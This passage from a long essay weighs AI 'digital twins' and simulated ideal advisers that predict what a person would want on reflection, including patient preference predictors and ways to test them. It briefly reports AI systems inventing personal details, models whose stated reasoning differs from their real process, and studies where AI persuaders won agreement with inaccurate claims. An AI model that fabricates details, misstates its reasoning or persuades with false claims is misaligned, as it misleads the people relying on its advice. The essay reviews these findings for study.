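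Talking about the future with an AI system can also leave people less sure of their plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a randomized trial by Soh and colleagues, in which people reflected on their careers either with GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. Both groups chose a goal, planned steps towards it and imagined their future selves. Those who talked to GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans. A measure of commitment can't show whether they had noticed real problems or the conversation had unsettled them for no good reason.

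### What if the copies have experiences?

The future selves in these studies talked about mornings on the porch and pride in their students, but they may have felt nothing. If so, a simulated gardener resembles Mary in her room, who has a vast library about colour but no experience of it. It could still predict the monk's reactions, much as Mary might predict from brain science that red would make people's hearts beat faster. But if Sobel is right that an adviser must live certain lives to appreciate them, nobody in the simulation would meet that requirement.

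Suppose instead that the copies do have experiences. Each copy of the monk would have a life that could go well or badly for him, and nobody could find out that a life was bad without running it. A thousand copies living forty years each would live 40,000 years in total. If one life in ten were miserable, the program would create 4,000 years of misery to advise a monk who has perhaps forty years left to live.

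Even with the monk's consent, a copy who had been a gardener for thirty years could reasonably object to being switched off once he had given his report. He might have a wife and children, who would also be simulated people if the simulation were realistic enough. The designer could end each simulation early, but a copy who had gardened for only a year couldn't report what forty years of gardening are like.

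Making the copies less lifelike would reduce the risk of harming them, but it might also remove the experience they were run to provide. If Paul is right about the duplicate's report, a thousand copies of the monk could live as gardeners, and suffer, without him learning what it is like to be one.

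## Whether a simulated adviser speaks for the person

A simulated gardener might tell the monk, "I'm glad I left." Whether or not anything in the program feels glad, that "I" can't refer to the monk, who is still in the monastery. Railton's A+ can more plausibly use "I" to refer to A, because A+ is by definition A with more knowledge and better reasoning. If A+ wants A to leave, leaving is what A would want for himself if he were fully informed. A program is a separate object built to resemble A, and its builder has to show that it does. The program's output is a prediction of what an informed A would want, even if it is worded as A's own wish.

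### Why "twin" misleads

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that the name "digital twin" implies a resemblance that nobody has achieved. Engineers first used the term for computer models of machines. Sensors keep these models up to date, and engineers can check their predictions against measurements. Engineers don't confuse a turbine with its model, but someone who talks to a simulated relative may well feel in touch with the real person.

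They describe three things "twin" could mean when the original is a person. In the weakest sense, a program is a twin if people who know the person can't reliably tell its answers from the person's own. A stricter sense also requires the program to draw on the memories and experiences that shaped the person, and to act as one consistent character at work, at home and among friends. The strictest also requires it to have experiences like the person's. They conclude that current systems aren't twins in any of these senses.

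Researchers tested DigiDan, a model trained on Dennett's writings, by putting ten questions to Dennett, collecting four answers to each from the model, and asking readers to pick out Dennett's. Annoni and colleagues report that experts and readers of a philosophy blog could reliably do so, while Lang reports that the answers were not "reliably distinguishable". Both descriptions could fit the same result, because readers who were right 50% of the time would do far better than the 20% expected from guessing but would still be wrong half the time.

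The first reading also sets the wrong test for an ideal adviser. The monk's friends know him as he is now. If he were informed, he might say things that nobody in the monastery would recognise as his, so a program that perfectly predicted the informed monk could fail the test, while one that repeated his present opinions would pass.

The second reading includes a more useful requirement, that a program should be right for the right reasons. Annoni and colleagues imagine a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit that correctly infers his love of photography from the fact that many people of his background take photographs. A better model would infer it from his many trips to photograph Venice. The monk could examine a reason drawn from his own life and say whether it was true of him. The third reading seems stricter than advice requires, since a program could predict a wish without having it.

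Annoni and colleagues suggest calling these programs role-playing systems, because an audience can find an actor convincing without taking the actor's lines as the character's own testimony. They admit that this label also needs more study. Cristina Voinea and colleagues have the opposite complaint about the word "twin". They think it claims too little, because a twin is a different individual, while the program simulates the person themselves.

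What a program is called matters most when the person it simulates can't correct it. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "psychological twin" that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. Annoni and colleagues fear that relatives who hear a recommendation in the patient's manner of speaking may defer to it even when they know something about the patient that the program doesn't take into account.

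### Handing over a decision

People may not want an algorithm to choose for them even when they expect it to choose well. Bloom and Paul, in *Uncomfortable Decisions*, start from a joke about a behavioural economist agonising over a job offer. She yells "For God's sake, this is serious!" when a friend reminds her that she teaches decision-making and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up.

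The psychologist Paul Bloom and L. A. Paul point out that people happily use ratings and statistics as information, even about cancer treatment, but become uncomfortable when a procedure makes the decision for them. They doubt that distrust of the procedure explains this discomfort, because the economist may sincerely believe that weighing pros and cons is useful. They suggest two other explanations. One is autonomy, which means making the decision oneself, on any grounds, such as choosing a hotel because its name recalls one's honeymoon. The other is authenticity, which in their sense requires people to imagine each possible life well enough to know what they are choosing, and to choose in a way that is true to themselves.

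They then imagine a benevolent AI system that knows a great deal about the economist, works out which job people similar to her have liked most, and chooses it for her. They stipulate that she will probably end up happier, but her decision is neither autonomous nor authentic. If the system instead gives her the figures and lets her choose, the decision is autonomous but still not authentic.

Bloom and Paul disagree about this second arrangement. Bloom thinks most people would accept it if they trusted the data. Paul thinks they would still be uneasy, because such choices change who a person is. Suppose someone would rate their happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist, but would find life much more satisfying as a pianist. A system that measured only happiness would recommend dentistry, and might replace the person's present preferences instead of satisfying them. Bloom answers that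 the system could also report on meaning and purpose. In some studies, for example, parents have less pleasure than other people but more meaningful lives.

Bloom answers the charge that a single number leaves too much out, but not the objection about replacement, because a fuller report from the dentist would still express a dentist's values. Both authors agree that whether people care about authenticity is a question for experiments.

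People's discomfort with simulated advice gives designers a reason to leave the decision with the user, but it isn't evidence that the advice is bad or that the user will decide better. Bloom and Paul give the example of a website that chooses better books for someone than they choose for themselves. A reader who knows this and still insists on choosing may enjoy their reading less.

### The same prediction in a familiar voice

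Suppose the system delivers its recommendation to the economist in her own voice, as an older self who took the job. She may feel less as though a stranger is deciding for her, which makes the objection harder to notice but leaves two parts of it unanswered. If she simply obeys, she has still handed over the decision, and if she hasn't imagined the two lives, hearing the advice in her own voice doesn't change that.

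A first-person account that described particular mornings and colleagues could help her imagine a life, though a third-person account could include the same details. The details also have to be accurate, but a program can easily invent them, as the simulated 60-year-old did with the reporter's dead mother.

The first-person voice also makes uncertainty harder to interpret. If the monk's simulated self says "I'm torn about whether you should leave", this could mean that an informed monk would be torn between two good lives, or that the program has too little evidence to predict what he would want. The monk might reasonably follow his own inclination in the first case and look for more evidence in the second. A program that described its own uncertainty in the third person would avoid the confusion.

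A designer could check the voice's influence by presenting the same prediction to some people as a plain estimate, such as "a 60% chance that you would want to stay outside after a year". If people follow the voice much more often than the estimate, the voice is making the prediction more persuasive without adding evidence.

### An adviser that argues with its user

Lang presents a personalized adviser's output as a prediction of what users would tell themselves if they were more like the person they wish to be, not as a statement of what they ought to value. This is easier to defend than a claim to speak for a fully informed self, but it ties the advice to aspirations that may change.

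Lang calls the resulting difficulty the Anchoring Problem. Suppose the program reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals, and she replies that she doesn't hold them. The program may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be disowning the ideal because she wants to eat meat. If the program accepts whatever she says, which Lang calls chasing the horizon, it will endorse any excuse she makes. If it instead drops anchor by sticking to its original model of her, it will hold her to any values she has outgrown.

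Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the program and the user discuss the matter and the program can challenge her but not overrule her. It asks whether she ever held the ideal, what she felt when reminded of it and what has changed. She needs to explain a sudden, large change more fully than a small one. The program should be able to explain why it questions her answers, and it leaves its model unchanged if the evidence is inconclusive.

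Lang also looks for signs in people's feelings, drawing on the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration. Someone giving in to temptation may feel they are betraying themselves, whereas someone whose values have changed may feel estranged from the old ones. Lang thinks these signs can mislead, because Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery. The monk might feel like a traitor for years after leaving, even if he had sincerely come to want another life.

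Lang quotes an earlier objection to personalized advisers from the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025), who says that such a program "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Queloz thinks that values don't form a tidy system, so nobody can settle a new case just by extending a person's past judgments. Lang replies that the objection works only against advisers that dictate an answer, but agrees that some choices are for the person to make. This concession matters for simulated ideal advisers too, because an accurate forecast that the monk will stay gives him no reason to stay if his options are closely matched and he must commit himself to one.

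### Who else might be speaking

Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, adds a political objection to co-reasoning, drawn from the political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which prioritizes preventing the worst abuses of power over achieving the greatest good. The objection is that a user and a program with superhuman recall are not equal partners in an argument. In a passage that Lang quotes, Queloz imagines the program telling a user "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions" and dismissing the present view as an outlier.

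Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist. A user who heard about the same pattern from thirty friends and relatives, or found it in an old journal, would be right to take it seriously.

The count is weaker evidence than this suggests. Someone who has lapsed today and someone who has genuinely changed today would both have felt differently on the 132 earlier occasions. The record therefore shows that today's view is unusual, but not, by itself, whether it is a lapse or a change. The monk has presumably wanted to stay on thousands of days. If that number could outweigh any new view, nothing he learned about gardening could ever count.

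Queloz also worries that companies or governments could use the program to manipulate people. Lang answers that an adviser built to his design would have a "single intake valve": once paired with a user, it would take in data only from that user. Outsiders could then influence it only through a few basic commitments about logic, evidence and how values change. Lang thinks designers might need to disclose some of these commitments. He leaves open how anyone could verify that a company had followed the design.

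The valve also doesn't keep out every outside influence, because Lang's adviser begins as an ordinary language model and already has whatever leanings its training gave it when the valve closes. Two programs could take in only the monk's data and still give him opposite advice, as the worked example of two models with different priors showed.

Advertising already raises the problem of verification. Swissinfo reports that OpenAI chooses advertisements in ChatGPT based on users' conversations but has promised to label them and keep them from affecting its answers. Salvi, a critic quoted in the article, says such systems are hard to trust unless outside auditors can inspect the model. The monk would have the same difficulty with an adviser sold by a garden tool company, because nothing in the conversation would show whose interests had shaped the advice.

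Queloz's last worry is that personalization turns injustices into private projects of self-improvement. For example, a nurse on an understaffed ward might ask for help with exhaustion and get a plan for becoming more resilient. Lang says this depends on the user, since someone with political aspirations would get help with those. This answer leaves out the nurse who has never thought of the exhaustion as political. But an informed adviser could, without imposing any values, tell the nurse how many staff other hospitals employ, since supplying missing facts is part of an ideal adviser's job.

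Queloz proposes that preventing domination should take priority, that the public should be able to contest the norms such programs follow, and that some civic burdens should not be open to personalization. Lang accepts the first proposal and also the second, though with reservations about its scope. He thinks a program that pushed the third on its users would no longer be personalized.

### Predicting the end of reflection, or helping with the next step

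One design for a simulated adviser predicts what a person would conclude after reflection and gives them that conclusion. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) imagines a small-scale version, in which recommender systems are trained on what users would endorse in the long term instead of what holds their attention. The other design helps people reflect and leaves each step to them. Koralus's *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025) describes a dilemma that this design has to avoid. Complex decisions may overwhelm people who have no help, but people who get the wrong help may lose their autonomy to whoever controls the options they see.

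The program's errors are easier to correct if it helps the monk with each step. Even rare mistakes add up when a program has to predict many steps in a row. If the monk takes the steps himself, the program has to predict only the next one, and he can correct a mistake before the program predicts another step.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a simple system of this second type to teach a language model to judge behaviour as a particular person would. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated character gather apples on a grid it shared with three others, and judged whether the character behaved respectfully.

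Each participant commented on a few varied examples. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others, and the participant explained whether each one mattered. Participants whose views changed could judge the examples again, and seven of the 21 did. Next, the program selected the case with the highest uncertainty, calculated as 1 minus the gap between its probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful". A case at 50% each scored 1, and a case at 90% and 10% scored 0.2. The participant judged and explained that case too, and the model used the whole conversation to judge new cases.

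A second study gave nine people dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The researchers compared the system with a version that had people's comments on examples but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples per person. The dialogue system used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second.

| How the model learned | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
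|---|---|---|
| Comments and reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Comments only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures measure how well each model matched participants' judgments. Those in the first column weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%. On respectful behaviour, where people disagreed more, the dialogue system did better than either network, although it used far fewer examples. One participant cared only about whether the character stayed in its own part of the grid, while three others each considered seven features. On the driving dilemmas, where people agreed more, the networks did better with their 30 examples.

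The gain from the dialogue may have come from bringing out what participants already thought or from changing what they thought. Participants labelled the test cases after talking to the system, and several said in interviews that its suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. The dialogue model had a record of those suggestions and people's responses to them, which the comparison model lacked. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from predicting opinions that the dialogue had helped to form. The participants were also few, all came from one university, and judged how machines should act, not what was good for their own lives.

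A program can steer people towards a conclusion without stating it. Bocconi University gives the example of an assistant that, when asked for a restaurant, asks whether the user wants meat or fish, then whether the place should be elegant or informal. Each question is reasonable, but together they can determine where the user eats. Similarly, a program that asked the monk about his devotion before mentioning other lives could lead him down one of the two paths described earlier, although every step would feel like his own. The program could reduce this risk by showing him its planned questions and letting him reorder them.

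The second design is limited by what the person can do. The monk has limited time and patience, and he can't use the design to consult a version of himself who knows everything or has spent forty years in each life. It can't help an unconscious patient, for whom a prediction may be the only way to use the program's information. It may also fail to help the monk if some prejudice prevents him from taking the first step.

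The two designs can work together if predictions are used to prompt reflection. The program could show the monk that men with similar histories often missed communal prayer after leaving, then have him say whether he thinks he would. It could also suggest that he spend a month working in the monastery's own garden. His response would improve the next prediction, and he would learn something about gardening that didn't depend on the program.

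### Advice the monk could use

The monk could use a prediction more safely if it came with reasons he could follow. "You have often written that you are happiest working outdoors, and a gardener does that most days" lets him check the record and say whether the point matters to him, while "Your informed self would leave" gives him little to think about. Such a reason also answers part of Rosati's worry that people may not care what an idealized self wants, because it appeals to something he already cares about.

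The program's stated reason for a recommendation must also be the real one. Lang wants the program's explanations to describe accurately how it works, but notes that language models' accounts of their reasoning have sometimes differed sharply from the actual process. A designer could test the stated reason by deleting the monk's remarks about working outdoors and seeing whether the recommendation changed.

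The program should show how much its answer varies when a designer changes the model or the order of the arguments. If eight of twenty runs recommend staying, the monk needs to know that, and whether the runs differ because of facts about him or because of the models. Otherwise he may mistake a difference between models for a conflict in himself.

He must also be able to refuse the advice without justifying his decision, though Lang's program may prompt him for a justification before it revises its model of him. Although he might be turning down a better life, he would be rejecting a program's estimate of what his informed self wants, and he may have a good reason to doubt that estimate before he can put the reason into words.

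## Testing predictions of what someone would want on reflection

The monk could settle some of his doubts about the program if he could check its estimate of what he would want with full information. Someone can easily check a forecast of how he will vote in the next election for abbot by counting the votes. But nobody ever becomes fully informed, so none of the answers people have given in surveys, interviews or letters shows what an informed monk would say. The estimate therefore has no "ground truth", the term researchers use for the known correct answers against which they check predictions.

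Collecting more of the usual data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose two programs predict how much the monk would want to leave after a given number of months spent learning about life outside, on a scale from −10 (sure to stay) to +10 (sure to leave). Both start at −2 and add a quarter of a point each month, so both reach +4 after two years. One program continues at the same rate and reaches +10 after four years. The other subtracts a quarter of a point each month after the second year, to reflect novelty wearing off, and is back at −2 after four years. If researchers have never followed anyone for more than two years, all their observations fit both programs equally well.

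Scientists in other fields also extrapolate, and they often choose the simpler rule or run the experiment for longer. Simplicity is a poor guide here because novelty often wears off. Following people for four years would show which program was right about the fourth year, but the programs could still disagree about the tenth, and no experiment lasts long enough to make anyone fully informed.

Models can have similar test scores and still behave differently. Zhang and Ma gave six models the records of participants in Twin-2K-500, and the models' average accuracy over 17 tasks ranged only from 67.8% to 72.0%. Zhang and Ma then checked whether the models reproduced 16 effects found in the human participants. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, while Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced only five. One of the tasks tested whether people stick with a plan because they have already spent money on it. The effect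 ran in the opposite direction in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash.

### Whether a twin measures what it claims to measure

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A maths test full of difficult English words may partly measure English, even if its scores look reasonable. Zhang and Ma use personality questionnaires to examine the construct validity of digital twins.

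A score for openness, for example, combines answers to several items, and an item's loading measures how strongly it is related to the others. On one questionnaire, more than half of the items had significantly different loadings in the twins' answers than in people's, and no model passed the full test of equivalence. A twin and its human could therefore get the same openness score even though their answers were related in different ways. If a model linked love of quiet to love of independence more tightly than people do, it might wrongly predict from the monk's love of quiet that he would enjoy living alone.

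Prompts can also change more than a designer intends. Zhang and Ma point out that if a prompt describes someone as 65, the model may fill in details about the person's health, income and retirement that the prompt doesn't mention. Idealizing someone in a prompt seems especially likely to have this effect. A designer who writes that the monk now understands life outside the monastery wants to change only his knowledge. But people who know a lot about ordinary working life are mostly not monks, so the model may also make him less devout. A designer could check this by asking the simulated monk about things the new knowledge shouldn't affect, such as his feelings about his brother. If those answers change, the prompt has probably changed more than his knowledge.

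Zhang and Ma used real answers from part of the sample to correct some of the twins' errors. The correction removed most of the error in average trait scores but did little to improve the match between people and their twins on individual items. Even this partial correction is impossible for informed selves, because there are no real answers from them.

### Informing people and asking again

The most direct test is to record a program's forecast, give people some of the information they lacked, and ask them again. Deliberative polls, such as the South Korean reactor panel and America in One Room, inform people and ask them again on a large scale. Simulations of those two events mostly failed to predict how people's views would change.

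A fair test needs a comparison group that answers twice without receiving any information, because reflecting on a preference can change it, as Railton noted. Researchers should also check that the program predicts better than assuming nobody will change their mind.

Before trying to build a more accurate program, researchers could also give two groups the same arguments in different orders. If the group that hears about devotion first ends up with different views from the group that hears about comparison first, at least some people have no single informed view for a program to predict.

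A small study of advance care planning, in which people record their treatment wishes in case they later can't decide, shows how details can change what people want. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 whether they would want doctors to try to restart their hearts in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagreed. Participants could revise their stated preferences between scenarios, and nine did. What they valued in daily life stayed fairly stable, while their goals for treatment and the pain or cost they would accept changed more.

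Much like an idealization, the scenarios gave participants details that a standard form leaves out. But participants also read an AI system's recommendation after each scenario, and some changed their preferences partly to steer the system. So the added details may not have caused all the changes.

A program that passed such a test on many people would show that it can predict how a particular briefing affects people like those tested. Zhang and Ma found that information selected for its relevance to a personality trait predicted the trait about as well as a person's full record did. The most relevant information for predicting changes of mind might be how the person has changed their mind before, which questionnaires seldom record.

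### Predicting later views

Researchers could also give a model everything the monk wrote before he was thirty and have it predict his views at forty. The model's training data would need to end before he turned thirty, since otherwise it might include information about later events that affected those views.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time and through changes in health, while about 30% changed unpredictably. A program that always predicted no change would therefore be right about 70% of the time, but it would be wrong about the patients whose preferences change, for whom a program might be most useful.

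People's later views are not always better informed than their earlier ones. The monk might read nothing about gardens for ten years and become more attached to the monastery, or illness might make him afraid of leaving. A program could predict either change perfectly and still be wrong about what he would want if he understood both lives. Researchers could count only the changes that came from learning, but someone would have to decide which kinds of learning are improvements.

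Current twins also seem to make little use of information about time. Zhang and Ma used surveys from successive stages of the COVID-19 pandemic and included the date and what was happening in the models' prompts. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely affected how well they predicted people's answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy ranged only from 0.765 to 0.770 across prompts with different dates and events.

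### Changing the wording, the order and the model

Stability is the easiest of these properties to test because a designer doesn't have to question anyone. The designer can reword the prompt, reverse the order of the arguments or switch models, and see whether the prediction changes.

A stable prediction can still be false, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilos too heavy. Models that share a prior may agree about what the informed monk would want and all be wrong. Averaging answers over many prompts reduces the effect of accidental wording but does not remove any bias that the prompts share.

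Instability is also harder to interpret for an informed self than for a survey answer. If changing the order of the arguments changes the program's answer, the program may be unreliable, or the order may affect the real monk too. The test on two groups of real people could help distinguish these explanations, at least for arguments short enough to hear in an afternoon.

### Asking whether the person endorses the prediction

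It seems natural to test the predicted advice by asking the monk whether he agrees with it, since he knows himself better than any researcher does. But the more readily he would have agreed with the opposite advice, the less his agreement supports the prediction.

Suppose 70% of people endorse the advice a program predicts their informed selves would give, and 60% of a similar group endorse the opposite advice when the program argues for it equally well. Based on these rates, assume the monk has a 70% chance of endorsing correct advice and a 60% chance of endorsing wrong advice. If the program is as likely to be right as wrong, then in 100 cases he would endorse 35 of the 50 correct pieces of advice and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. His endorsement should therefore raise our confidence that the advice is correct only from 50% to about 54% (35 out of 65).

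If only 10% of people endorsed the opposite advice, his endorsement would raise our confidence to 35/40, or about 88%. The 70% figure is almost useless without this second rate. We also have to treat the program's predictions as the correct answers when setting the two rates, because nobody can check the advice with an informed self.

Sim and colleagues' study tested whether people endorsed an AI's recommendations, but not whether they would also have endorsed the opposite advice. Participants recorded their own choice in each scenario, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o with its reasons and said whether it matched what they would want. They endorsed 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%). But only 56 of the 75 matched the choice the participant had just made. In the other 19, GPT-4o recommended the opposite choice, and participants endorsed nine of these.

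Those nine endorsements could be evidence for or against the system. Its reasons may have reminded people of something they cared about, as a good adviser would, or people may have given in to a fluent argument. Kenny Choo, who led the project, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating 86.7% as a measure of success. High agreement could mean that people acquiesced, trusted a machine too readily, or used a model that tends to produce agreeable answers. One participant said the system had given her words for what she felt, and Choo points out that people who adopt a program's words may also adopt the position those words express.

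NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a related project, reports 86.7% agreement for an early prototype, which appears to be the same figure. For predicting what people would choose, the fairer number is 56 out of 75, or about 75%. Guessing whatever most participants wanted in each scenario would have done almost as well, matching 53 of the 75 choices.

### How easily people can be argued into agreement

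Endorsement is weaker evidence because language models are good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. In text conversations, each persuader tried to increase someone's agreement with a position on British policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them, but the AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

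The advantage seems to come from how much information the systems can supply. An unconstrained system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

People also had trouble recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. A program could therefore win the monk's endorsement with a mistaken account of gardening.

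The experiments were about public policy, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade. People may be harder to persuade about their own lives. The AI systems' advantage was also somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue, and the monk knows a lot about himself, though very little about the garden.

These results suggest that the arguments for the two options in an endorsement test should be about the same length and contain similar numbers of claims, and that someone should check the facts on both sides. Researchers should also repeat the question months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the monk still endorsed the advice after that long, his answer would probably depend less on the conversation. But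 people can forget good reasons as easily as bad ones, so a later change of mind wouldn't prove that the advice was wrong.

### Patients who cannot confirm the answer

Hospitals already have to predict what patients would want when they cannot ask them. In many countries, relatives of an unconscious patient must use substituted judgment, which means trying to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they could decide, and a moral claim that the right choice is the one the patient would have made. Accuracy tests can only check answers to the counterfactual question.

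Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting patients' choices from surveys of people with similar demographics. Critics objected that this wouldn't respect a patient as an individual, so Brian Earp and others proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, which they call a "psychological twin". P4 would be a language model trained on the patient's own data, such as emails, health records or interviews, to predict which treatment they would have wanted when they were last able to decide for themselves. Railton idealizes people much more than this, because he imagines them knowing everything rather than just being able to think and choose.

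Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that nobody can fully confirm a preference predictor's answers. There may be no record of what the patient thought about the treatment, and the patient can't answer now. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask afterwards. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed them, so they might answer differently than they would have before.

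Earp and colleagues propose testing the predictor by giving people hypothetical medical scenarios and comparing their choices with the guesses made by the predictor and by their relatives. Researchers could also study people who are likely to lose the ability to decide, comparing the predictions with what these people say shortly beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards. According to Sim and colleagues, relatives misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The tests can show whether the predictor does better than that, but not whether someone who makes a hypothetical choice in good health would choose the same thing when actually ill.

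Starke and colleagues built a first prototype, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. Earp and colleagues report that it was up to 70.6% accurate, similar to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. The prototype used different machine-learning methods from the proposed P4, so it doesn't show that a personalized language model would work.

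*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which patient a person would choose to receive a kidney after seeing examples of that person's choices. The results give some reason for doubt, since including twenty examples in the prompt produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same examples was about 82% accurate in one version of the task and 76% in another, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. Fine-tuning, which Earp and colleagues propose, might use it better.

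### Objections and replies

Several critics doubt that language models are accurate enough for hospitals. Earp and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this and that the right comparison is with relatives, who also make mistakes. This is fair, but they overstate how well the models compare. They cite Park and colleagues' result of about 85% and say that such accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. That figure is normalized by how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. The simulations matched about 69% of participants' answers, close to the two-thirds usually reported for relatives, and the survey questions weren't about medical treatment.

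Starke and Jox worry that a personalized model might fall back on its prior even if the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that different methods of fine-tuning might solve. But nobody yet knows how much fine-tuning would help, and the problem would be worst for patients with unusual values who had never discussed the treatment.

Another objection is that doctors and relatives need to understand a patient's reasons, whereas a language model only predicts. Earp and colleagues answer that the model can point to evidence for people to judge. For example, it might find an email in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate, and his relatives could decide whether it applies. This is probably the most trustworthy way to use the system, although once relatives have the email they may not need the prediction.

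Critics also argue that hospitals should help more people write advance directives instead of using a program to predict their wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort to do so have had limited success, and they accept a suggestion that the two methods could be combined. The program would draft a directive while the person was still able to approve or correct it. Because the person could then endorse a prediction that nobody could otherwise confirm, the draft should present the alternatives fairly, and they should have time to change their mind.

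Some critics fear that relatives will find it hard to disagree with a computer's numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues would make the system optional and leave people responsible for the decision. One reviewer of their paper doubted that this would be enough, because even an optional system might make relatives feel obliged to use it. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and recommend starting with small, carefully controlled trials that measure this pressure.

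The hardest question is what the program should predict. Schwan, one of the critics, asks whether it should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues prefer the choice that fits the patient's deeper values. For example, they don't think doctors should withhold an injected drug from an unconscious patient who would have refused it only because of an extreme fear of needles.

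This brings the predictor closer to an ideal adviser but makes the proposed test less suitable. The person with the fear of needles may refuse the drug in a hypothetical scenario. A predictor that looked past the fear and recommended the drug would then be marked wrong, and one that copied the refusal would be marked right. Researchers could instead ask people which of their own choices they regard as mistakes, but that would again depend on what people endorse.

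### What a defensible claim would include

A designer can still make a limited claim about what someone would want on reflection, but it should specify the idealization, including what the person would learn, for how long and in what order. For example, the claim could be about what someone would want "after a month's work in a garden and a conversation with two former monks" rather than "if he were fully informed", which doesn't describe any procedure.

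The designer should also report how far the prediction goes beyond the cases researchers have tested. Suppose a program's forecasts are right 85% of the time after an hour's briefing, 78% after a week of trying something new and 70% after a month. That decline is a good reason to trust its forecasts of what people would want after ten years even less, but it doesn't show how much less. It also matters who was tested, since success with students choosing summer jobs would be weak evidence about a man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood.

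Finally, the claim needs a probability, and some evidence that the program's probabilities have been reliable. A program is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the things it gives a 60% chance actually happen. With invented figures, a report to the monk might read:

> If you did a month of garden work and were given a fair account of both lives, there is a 60% chance that you would want to spend a year outside. Different models and wordings gave estimates between 45% and 75%. In trials with 200 people who spent a month doing unfamiliar work, forecasts of about 60% came true 57% of the time. None of those people had grown up in a monastery, and no trial lasted longer than a month.

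The monk could compare that report with his own month in the garden. If the program gave the same 60% for what he would want with complete knowledge of both lives, the trials would not support that number, because none of them tested that kind of forecast.
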